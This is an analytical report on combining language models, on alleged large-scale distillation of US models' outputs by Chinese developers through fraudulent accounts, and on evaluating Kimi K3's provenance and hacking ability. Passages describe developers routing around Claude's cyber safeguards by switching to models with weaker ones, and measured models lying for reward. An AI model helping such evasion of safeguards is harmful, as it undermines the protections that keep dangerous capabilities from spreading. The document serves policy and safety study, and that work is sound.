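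### Whether several models beat the best one

Systems that leave each model intact and choose among their answers face a strict limit. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that if every model gets a question wrong, no method of choosing between their answers can get it right:

$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \beta$$

where $\beta$ is the share of questions that all the models fail. Chen tested 67 models on the maths benchmark MATH-500. The best one answered 83.6% correctly, and all of them failed 5.2% of the questions, so a perfect selector would have scored 94.8%.

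Real selectors achieved far smaller gains. On an easier mix of tests, a trained selector choosing among 15 models scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for always using the best model. When Chen asked GPT-5-mini to choose, it picked the same model every time. Majority votes among three models scored lower on average than the best of the three, by 2 points on the easier tests and 10 on a harder one, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Three different models of similar quality beat three attempts by the best single model, but only by about 2.7 points.

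This limit doesn't apply when models build on each other's work, as they do in task splitting. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7B model to give instructions to much stronger models. The resulting system beat each of its members on tests of coding and graduate-level science.

The Japanese company Sakana AI developed this approach into a commercial product. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), its Fugu-Ultra model writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step, Fugu-Ultra chooses a model, assigns it a subtask and selects which earlier results to pass to it. The available models include Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Fugu-Ultra beat the best of those three on seven of eleven benchmarks, tied on one and lost on three. Its largest leads were 4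 to 5 points, all in coding.

That is a real gain over a demanding baseline, since the best of the three models varied from test to test. But most of the rival models' scores came from their own developers, who may have used different test setups. The comparison also doesn't include a single model allowed the same number of calls, so some of the gain may come from the extra calls rather than from combining different models. In a separate test of machine-learning research, Fugu-Ultra's lead over the best single model was smaller than the variation between runs. Early users were less impressed than the benchmarks would suggest. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collects complaints that Fugu-Ultra was slow and, on some coding tasks, worse than a single leading model, although several users found it good at reviewing code.

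### Which models these methods can reach

Systems like Fugu need only the text that models output, so hiding a model's probabilities doesn't stop them. Emulated fine-tuning needs the large model's probability for every candidate token at every step, which most restricted models don't provide.

Having only partial access to GPT-3.5 limited what Liu and colleagues could do with proxy-tuning. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and did not support continuing a partly written answer, so they could change only single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on questions about recent news rose only from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though they had trained the small model on articles retrieved for those questions.

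Plain averaging of predictions can work with less access. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) shows that averaging is mathematically equivalent to picking one model at random to write each token. In principle, this method doesn't need the models' token probabilities, but the service would have to continue a partial answer one token at a time. Averaging also only blends the models, and cannot add one model's fine-tuning to another.

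Weight merging requires access to the models' weights, and Sakana AI gives this as a reason for coordinating closed models through text instead. Most restricted models therefore cannot be used in either emulated fine-tuning or weight merging.

Open-weight models have neither protection. Anyone can pair a large open model with a small specialist, including one released years later, or merge it with other versions of the same base. So far, these methods have mostly produced smaller gains than fine-tuning the large model directly. A developer that fine-tunes its open-weight model on the relevant skill during safety testing will therefore probably detect most of the capability these methods could add. Testing only the release version would miss that added capability.

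## Large-scale collection of US models' outputs by Chinese developers

Merging models requires access to their weights, which developers of restricted models rarely give, but anyone with an account can collect the text these models produce. Since early 2025, US companies have accused Chinese developers of collecting it on a scale far beyond the experiments described above. The companies' records are fairly good evidence of who sent the requests and what they asked for, but much weaker evidence of how much ability the Chinese models gained.

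### What the US companies reported

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. It repeated the charge on 12 February 2026 in a letter to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, and that Chinese developers had moved beyond copying reasoning traces and now combined generated data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferred answers. The same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

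Eleven days later, Anthropic published much larger numbers. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. It linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

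In a June letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a bigger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba of copying Claude to train a rival AI* dates the letter to 10 June and the campaign to between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice.

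| Company | February 2026 disclosure | September 2026 disclosure | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long agent tasks |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No new count | Agentic coding, tool use |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers |
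| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning traces, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Coding sessions, conversations, grading |

These are all Anthropic's own minimum counts. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, calls the earlier counts allegations rather than independently verified figures. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter because it competes with these companies and has asked Congress to penalise them. But large-scale collection very probably took place, because three US developers have reported similar activity and Anthropic's evidence about the accounts is specific.

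Zhipu's case is the most important for safety. Anthropic reports that before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises and collected solutions from another US developer's top model. It used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable, but gave up after Fable's cyber safeguards made the answers less useful, and its employees chose the other two models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Fable's safeguards therefore seem to have worked, but Zhipu could still use other models.

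### The US government's advisory

The US government had already sided with the companies in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said these campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory lists which US models each company used and what it wanted from them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities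 from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes one of the more recent examples, in which Z.ai used billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning.

The list for DeepSeek can't be right as written. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used twelve US models to train R1 and V3. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out later:

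| US model on the list | Release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025. That would explain Claude 3.7 and perhaps the Gemini previews, but not GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which didn't exist in mid-2025. Either the dates are wrong or the agencies combined several years' evidence under the well-known names V3 and R1.

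This matters because R1 is the best-known example of a Chinese model catching up. The only models on the list that were certainly available before R1 are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and neither produces long reasoning traces. The list doesn't include OpenAI's o1, which was available in late 2024 and would have been the obvious teacher for a reasoning model. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of taking o1's reasoning traces. DeepSeek may still have used o1, but the advisory adds little evidence that it did.

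Other details suggest careless compilation. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, although that is an open-weight model, and counts one Google image model twice, once under its nickname, Nano Banana. The agencies also say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but M2 came out a few weeks before Gemini 3 Pro.

This doesn't undermine the broader charge, which fits what the companies had reported, but it does weaken the agencies' strongest claim, that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy and not a supplement. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is a poor guide to what a model learned.

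### From exchanges to tokens

Nathan Lambert tried to work out how much text the February campaigns had produced. Writing in Interconnects, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and counted only Moonshot and MiniMax, which had 16.4 million exchanges between them:

$$16.4\ \text{million} \times 10{,}000 = 164\ \text{billion}, \qquad 16.4\ \text{million} \times 25{,}000 = 410\ \text{billion}$$

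Lambert rounded this to 150–400 billion tokens. The SFT dataset for Olmo 3, which he helped build, had 20 billion tokens, and he thinks making such a dataset ten times larger would be reasonable. The collected text could therefore have meaningfully improved the two companies' models.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumed length. Anthropic doesn't publish token counts or define an exchange, and an exchange could be anything from a one-word grade to a long worked solution. Other lengths from earlier in this account give much lower totals:

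| Tokens per exchange | Where the length comes from | Total | Multiple of Olmo 3's SFT set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,940 | Claude's answers in the chemistry study | 32 billion | 1.6 |
| 5,400 | DeepSeek's examples for its distilled models | 89 billion | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | Lambert's low assumption | 164 billion | 8 |
| 25,000 | Lambert's high assumption | 410 billion | 21 |

Agents complicate the count further because they usually send a new request at every step and include the earlier conversation each time. If each request counts as an exchange, one exchange may contain tens of thousands of tokens, most of which the developer already has.

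Lambert's range would give 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. That is far more than a developer would normally use for SFT. Either the average exchange was shorter than Lambert assumed, or Alibaba used much of the text for something else.

Some later writers have overstated what the estimate implies. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026) that even a third of Lambert's total would exceed R1's SFT dataset by "orders of magnitude". It cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the dataset contained 6.4 billion tokens. A third of Lambert's total is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is about one order of magnitude. The three companies also did not take equal shares. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to between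 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset.

### Why volume is a poor measure of ability gained

The developers probably never trained models directly on much of the text they collected. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it already had. Lambert describes most distillation as fairly benign processing of this kind, in which a developer uses many tokens to get a few good ones. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed the answers off as its Kimi model's, but Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least a portion of them.

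Counts can also be too low. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those conversations would look like ordinary use in Anthropic's records until somebody traced the sale.

Even when a developer trains on the answers, collecting more of them may not help. In s1, training on 1,000 well-chosen examples worked about as well as training on the full pool of 59,000. Lambert doesn't think distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' results.

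Lambert's clearest example is DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude. He considered this barely enough for a substantial experiment and expected a negligible effect on the company's next model, V4. Some of the requests asked Claude to grade answers, and others asked for politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions, probably to teach DeepSeek's models to avoid censored topics. Lambert thought a small team had collected the exchanges without most of the company knowing.

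That argument is convincing for a general model trained on trillions of tokens, but not for a single ability. In the chemistry study, training on 5,000 answers, a thirtieth of what DeepSeek collected, closed 38.8% of the gap on weapons tasks. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had all covered organic synthesis, they might have mattered a great deal.

Lambert's assessment also dates from February, and DeepSeek no longer looks like a small user. It had 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in two weeks of July, 80 times the earlier total. Some of these were customer requests that DeepSeek forwarded to Claude, so its training data may have grown by less.

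Measuring the gain properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the collected text. The Center for a New American Security points out that outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and that a full-scale run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the gain either. Chinese models do relatively well on science and coding and worse on abstract puzzles, which could mean that science and coding are easier to distil or that the companies put more work into them.

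The Center still thinks the gains must be large, because otherwise so many competitive companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error". This is a reasonable argument that distillation is worth its cost. But the cost may be low, particularly for companies short of chips, and a cheap source of clean data can be worth having even if it doesn't account for most of a model's ability.

### Chinese replies and the Reuters review

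The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded when it covered the February disclosure. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* says that Alibaba had no comment on the June letter. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic'ten Çinli AI şirketlerine ağır suçlama*, a Turkish report, says that Moonshot and DeepSeek did not immediately respond in September.

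The Chinese government rejected the advisory and accused Washington of using it to hold back China's AI industry. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, the commerce ministry also said that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Some Americans do train on Chinese models' text. For example, the OpenThoughts project, which includes many researchers at US universities, used Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 as teachers. But it did so openly, with models whose developers had published the weights, and the ministry's reported statement includes no example of a US company using false accounts. How the text was obtained matters for deciding who broke the rules, but it doesn't affect measurements of transfer, because a student model learns the same thing from the same text either way.

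Evidence from the Chinese side comes mainly from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its article, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, appeared in The Straits Times in November 2026. Reuters found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use, and it describes several projects:

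- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate AI agents on programming problems.

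This evidence is valuable because the people doing the work wrote the documents, whereas the American accounts come from companies on the other side of the dispute. But the projects Reuters describes are published work on fairly small models. They confirm that Chinese developers train on US models' outputs, but don't show how much this has contributed to the leading Chinese models. The government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for industry and don't tell companies to use American models.

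Reuters also reports disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US models. A US official said the US government considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials told their US counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

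The two insiders' view is probably closer to the truth. DeepSeek's own account of R1 shows how much RL contributed, and other developers have since used similar methods successfully. The timing is also modest evidence against the claim that distillation alone keeps Chinese developers close. The Special Competitive Studies Project puts the US lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, at about 26 points in September 2023 and 3 in January 2025. The lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the alleged campaigns were under way. However, release dates affect these gaps, and the Chinese models might have fallen further behind without US models' outputs.

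### Realistic volumes and targets for a safety test

These cases give people who test models for dangerous abilities a rough idea of how many outputs a developer might collect. A university group trained on about 5,000 answers from a restricted model, while companies collected between 150,000 and 151 million exchanges. The chemistry study's 5,000 answers are therefore realistic for a small group, but far too few to represent a well-funded company.

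Limits on volume would have to be extremely strict to change this. Even a 99% cut, the highest figure in Anthropic's estimate for its newer defences, would leave Alibaba with 1.5 million exchanges, 300 times the size of the chemistry study's training set.

The main targets were coding, tool use and long reasoning, and none of the disclosures lists chemistry or biology. A realistic test would therefore involve training a student model on large amounts of ordinary coding and reasoning text, then measuring its performance on dangerous tasks. Anthropic says its research found that distilled models can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects. It has published no figures, and the narrow transfer in the chemistry study is partly evidence against this. Such an effect is most likely in cybersecurity, because harmless and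 harmful skills overlap most there.

Zhipu's campaign suggests two further conditions for a realistic test. Zhipu used one restricted model to write solutions and another to grade them, so a test student trained on only one model's answers may gain less than a student in a real campaign would. Zhipu also switched to models with weaker safeguards when Fable's safeguards interfered, so a developer that tests only what a student can learn from its own safeguarded model will miss what the student could learn from a competitor's.

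## Kimi K3: evaluating a model suspected of distillation

Counting exchanges can't settle how much a model gained from another developer's outputs, so people also look for signs in the finished model, as they did with Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. US officials accused Moonshot of building K3 with Claude Fable 5's outputs, researchers probed it for traces of Claude, and two government institutes tested its hacking ability within a week of its release. Moonshot probably did train on text from Claude models, but the evidence that Fable in particular made much difference is weak. There is also only weak support for the popular explanation that K3 scored poorly on hacking because distillation passed on Claude's general skills but not its dangerous ones.

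### The release and the accusation

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model at the time. Moonshot conceded that it still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), counts 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* adds that Moonshot did not submit the model for the White House's voluntary 30-day review.

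Six days after the announcement, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes the post, and CyberScoop notes that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions the day before, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT systems.

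The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation against Moonshot in their September advisory. Kratsios had made it without giving details, and the advisory adds little because its list of the US models that Moonshot used contains the mistakes described above. Anthropic's count of at least 23 million Moonshot exchanges with Claude between May and July is better evidence of copying, but it doesn't establish that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers. Any answers that Moonshot collected after 16 July came too late to be used in training K3.

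### Signs of Claude in K3's answers

Users soon noticed that K3 sometimes called itself Claude. On 17 July, researchers from the MATS programme asked K3 who it was ten times, with no prior instructions. It answered "Claude" four times and "Kimi" six times. Their study, *Unprompted, Kimi K3 claimed to be Claude in 40% of direct queries*, appeared on the forum LessWrong. None of the other six models they tested gave a wrong name. Because K3 gave only ten answers, the 95% confidence interval for the 40% rate is wide, from about 17% to 69%. When the researchers asked again three days later, K3 gave the right name every time. They suspect that Moonshot changed something on its servers.

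Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, ran similar probes with controls. According to the LessWrong study, most of K3's claims to be Claude came from one wording of the question, and Greenblatt's Qwen and GPT controls never claimed to be Claude in 48 attempts each. Greenblatt also wrote the start of K3's reply and let the model continue, a technique called prefill. K3 then produced dated version names such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which real Claude models never use for themselves.

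If Claude never uses the version names when writing about itself, K3 can't have learned them from Claude's answers about its identity. Programmers use these names to choose a version of Claude, so K3 may have seen them in records of Moonshot's own requests, or in public code and documentation. The example also names Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, so it is not evidence about Fable.

Wrong names are common too. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports another set of tests, in which 38 of 102 models called themselves a different model on at least one prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among them, but only on Chinese prompts. Kimi K2.5 gave another model's name 39% of the time. Moonshot released K2.5 in January, more than four months before Fable came out, so K3's 40% gives no reason to suspect Fable in particular.

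Lambert thinks Chinese models call themselves Claude because their developers use Claude's reasoning traces for supervised fine-tuning. That is plausible, but the web also contains more and more text by and about Claude, which could have the same effect. A commenter on the LessWrong study pointed out that a developer could automatically replace "Claude" with its own model's name before training. A model that always gives its own name may therefore have learned just as much from Claude as one that doesn't.

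The LessWrong researchers also tested whether telling a model it was Claude made it behave like Claude. They added one line, such as "You are Claude", to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), then measured how often each model lied when a lie would earn a reward and how often it showed certain stylistic habits.

| Share of answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | GLM 5.2 | GLM 5.2 as "Claude" | K3 | K3 as "Claude" |
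|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases like "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 12% | 42% | 11% | 11% |
| The word "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 28% | 69% | 56% | 48% |
| Em dashes | 0% | 92% | 54% | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| Lies | near 0% | near 0% | 63–69% | 22% | 1% | 1% |

Under a Claude identity, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 changed a great deal. It lied less, and its rate of uncensored answers on topics that the Chinese government censors rose from 17% to 85%. But other assistant identities also cut its lying, to between 20% and 40%, so part of the change was not specific to Claude.

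K3 hardly changed. The researchers suggest that any Claude text in its training blended into its default persona instead of forming a separate character. The experiment can't rule out that K3 learned very little from Claude, which would produce the same result. K3's honesty resembles Sonnet's and GPT-5.2's equally, and its punctuation is far closer to GPT-5.2's. Greenblatt likewise found that K3 describes its values much as Claude does, but that its hidden reasoning reads more like that of OpenAI's models. That resemblance may come from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, whose reasoning anyone can read. The September advisory lists a gpt-oss model among those Moonshot used.

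None of these tests measured ability. In *Open models recap*, a podcast, Lambert and Brand say that a model acquires its style and the name it uses for itself during supervised fine-tuning, but gets its strongest capabilities from reinforcement learning. K3 could therefore have learned to call itself Claude from a small amount of text that did little to raise its benchmark scores.

### Whether Fable can explain K3's gains

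Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied jokingly that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). But scaling01 puts Fable's launch 37 days before K3's, and Epoch AI dates it to 9 June. Xian may have been counting from a later, wider release.

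Even 37 days would be far too short to train a model of this size from scratch, but Moonshot could have distilled Fable by training a nearly finished model on some of its answers. Lambert still thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher, given how much work follows supervised fine-tuning. Mowshowitz disagrees. He thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, probably mostly Fable, but that distillation is far from the whole explanation.

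Lambert's view of Fable seems more likely, since the public evidence doesn't distinguish Fable from earlier Claude models. Moonshot had months to collect text from those earlier models, so Xian's dates don't rebut the broader charge that K3 learned from Claude.

K3's size is one alternative explanation for its scores. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, and Mowshowitz attributes many of its gains to this. However, K3 divides much of its network into 896 "experts" and uses only 16 of them for each token. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On Kimi K3* estimates that about 65 billion parameters are active at a time, compared with a guess of 650 billion for Claude Opus 4.8. If that is roughly right, K3 benefits less from its size than its total parameter count suggests. Moonshot says that changes to the model's design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as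 efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability.

Moonshot may also have had more computing power. Lambert thinks Chinese developers now have much more than they had for their previous models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US export controls cover. If he is right, the chips would help explain K3's gains without distillation from Claude.

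K3 was also not a sudden leap. Moonshot's main models had been climbing steadily on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

| Moonshot model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 140.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 |

Mowshowitz, using an unofficial early estimate, placed K3 exactly on the trend for Chinese models. Epoch's own score was somewhat higher. A straight line through the four earlier Moonshot models predicts about 154.5 for K3, nearly 3 points below its actual score. That gap is modest given the uncertainty in Epoch's score, which has a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7.

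This is decent evidence against a large boost from Fable alone. It is much weaker evidence against distillation in general, because the earlier models may have benefited from it too. In February, Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of collecting Claude's outputs, so distillation may explain part of the trend.

Lambert and Brand argue that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with K3 by training on its outputs. Inkling, a model from the American startup Thinking Machines, fits this argument. According to Fortune (2026), the startup used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for the model. Inkling scored 148.7 on Epoch's index, about the same as K2.5 and well below K3. But few developers have a base model as large as K3's, so their failure to catch up wouldn't show that distilled data was useless to Moonshot. Lambert says that even with free access to Claude's reasoning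 traces, he wouldn't know whether they would improve his team's open model.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who works at OpenAI, also doubts that distillation can explain K3's performance. His view carries some weight because his employer competes with Moonshot and has accused other Chinese developers of copying.

If Claude's text did help K3, it probably helped in post-training. Mowshowitz reports Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pre-training is about eight months behind the best US models. He thinks its post-training is closer to the frontier, at least partly because of distillation.

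### The joint British and American cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026. The assessment covers two tests.

Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a working attack. The benchmark has 41 flaws and gives credit for progress, from triggering a crash, to reading and writing the program's memory, to controlling what the program does next. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

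The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens.

| Result | K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
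| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3's zero at the highest level is unlikely to be bad luck. A model with a 10% chance of reaching that level on each flaw would fail on all 41 only about once in 75 tries. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best US models did so in six or seven. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. Real networks would be harder to attack, since the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

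The institutes turned off the system-level safeguards on the US models so that refusals would not lower their scores. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so they needed no change. Testing the models this way was right for comparing what they can do, but it doesn't show which would help an ordinary attacker most. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, Fable made no progress with its classifiers on. An attacker who couldn't get around those classifiers might therefore get more help from K3, despite its lower score.

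The evaluation was also narrow. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests. K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all involve the same piece of software. The institutes acknowledge that this makes K3's score less certain than the other models' scores.

### Did distillation leave the hacking skills behind?

K3 came much closer to the best US models on general tests. Its ECI of 157.3 is about 5 points below Fable's 162.5, or roughly four and a half months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. The two models' 90% intervals overlap slightly. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) rates K3 at 1543 and Fable at 1574 on a test of long office tasks. If these ratings work like chess ratings, Fable would win about 54% of direct comparisons.

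The Decoder suggests that this contrast arises because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests. A dataset of Claude's answers would therefore contain plenty of general knowledge and programming but little on exploits, and a model trained on it could match Claude on ordinary benchmarks without gaining its hacking ability. The chemistry study lends this some support, since transfer there fell off quickly outside the subject of the training answers. If The Decoder is right, safeguards that stop users from getting dangerous answers also limit the dangerous abilities that other models can gain through distillation.

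The contrast may be partly an illusion, because the scales measure different things. As scaling01 explains, Epoch's index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's ability $C$, the benchmark's difficulty $D$, and a slope $a$ that measures how sharply scores rise with ability:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.35, both invented values. K3, at 157.3, would score 28%, and Fable, at 162.5, would score 70%. A 5-point gap on the index can therefore become a gap of more than 40 percentage points on a single hard test, even if K3 has no special weakness in the subject. ExploitBench may not be as steep as this example, but we can't rule that out from the raw scores alone.

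Mathematics is a better check because Claude's classifiers don't block it. A separate article in The Decoder reports that K3 scored about 39% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert mathematics, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%. That gap is larger than on ExploitBench. K3 therefore seems to struggle with the hardest tasks even in a subject where Moonshot could have collected as many answers as it wanted.

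K3's score on a biology test is a more direct problem for The Decoder's explanation that Fable's refusals kept skills out of K3, since Fable's classifiers do block many biology requests. Mowshowitz reports that K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, an OpenAI test of judgment in computational biology, while Fable refused most of the questions. If the explanation were right, K3 should have done badly. However, this is one informally reported score on a test that doesn't measure weapons work, and K3 might have learned from other models.

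The timing is also a problem, because Fable's classifiers could have shaped Moonshot's data only if Moonshot collected much of it from Fable, which Lambert doubts. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models instead, and Zhipu's employees thought at least one of those, Opus 4.6, had weaker safeguards than Fable.

K3 may not even be unusually weak at cybersecurity, since the early results Mowshowitz collected conflict. A security researcher who posts as s1r1us found K3 worse than Grok 4.5 on most of their own tests, although Epoch ranks K3 higher overall. On another private benchmark, DeepSec, K3 was about level with GPT-5.5, as expected from its ECI. A third test, CyBench, was already too easy to separate the best models.

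Several other explanations fit the scores at least as well. Moonshot may have put little effort into training K3 for hacking. It reported no cyber benchmark results, which would fit that explanation, though companies also tend to leave out bad results. K3 may also be weaker at the hardest kinds of reasoning, which would account for the mathematics result too. Or the general tests may overstate its ability. Moonshot ran its own benchmarks at maximum effort, and on Artificial Analysis's office tasks K3 took nearly an hour on average and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

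The choice of comparison models also widens the gap. The institutes compared K3 with the US models that were best at hacking, but the figures for general ability compare it only with Fable. A fairer comparison would use the same US models for both kinds of test.

Distillation could still have passed on general skills better than hacking skills. K3's scores fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if Moonshot had never used Claude. For now, weakness at the hardest reasoning is the more convincing explanation, because it accounts for the results in both mathematics and hacking and requires no assumptions about Moonshot's training data.

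### After Moonshot released the weights

TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published K3's weights under a custom licence. Testers could then run the model on their own machines, without the hosting limits that had restricted the July evaluation. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI as planning to run K3 on the same 70 narrow cyber tests it had used to estimate how far other open models lag behind restricted ones.

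The July scores are also a less reliable guide to K3's danger because its weights are open, so other people can now train it further. Lambert suspects that K3 could still be made to perform much better, as is usual when a developer makes such a large jump in size. Brand points out that just loading the model takes a full server of Nvidia's B300 chips, so a small group would struggle to train it further.

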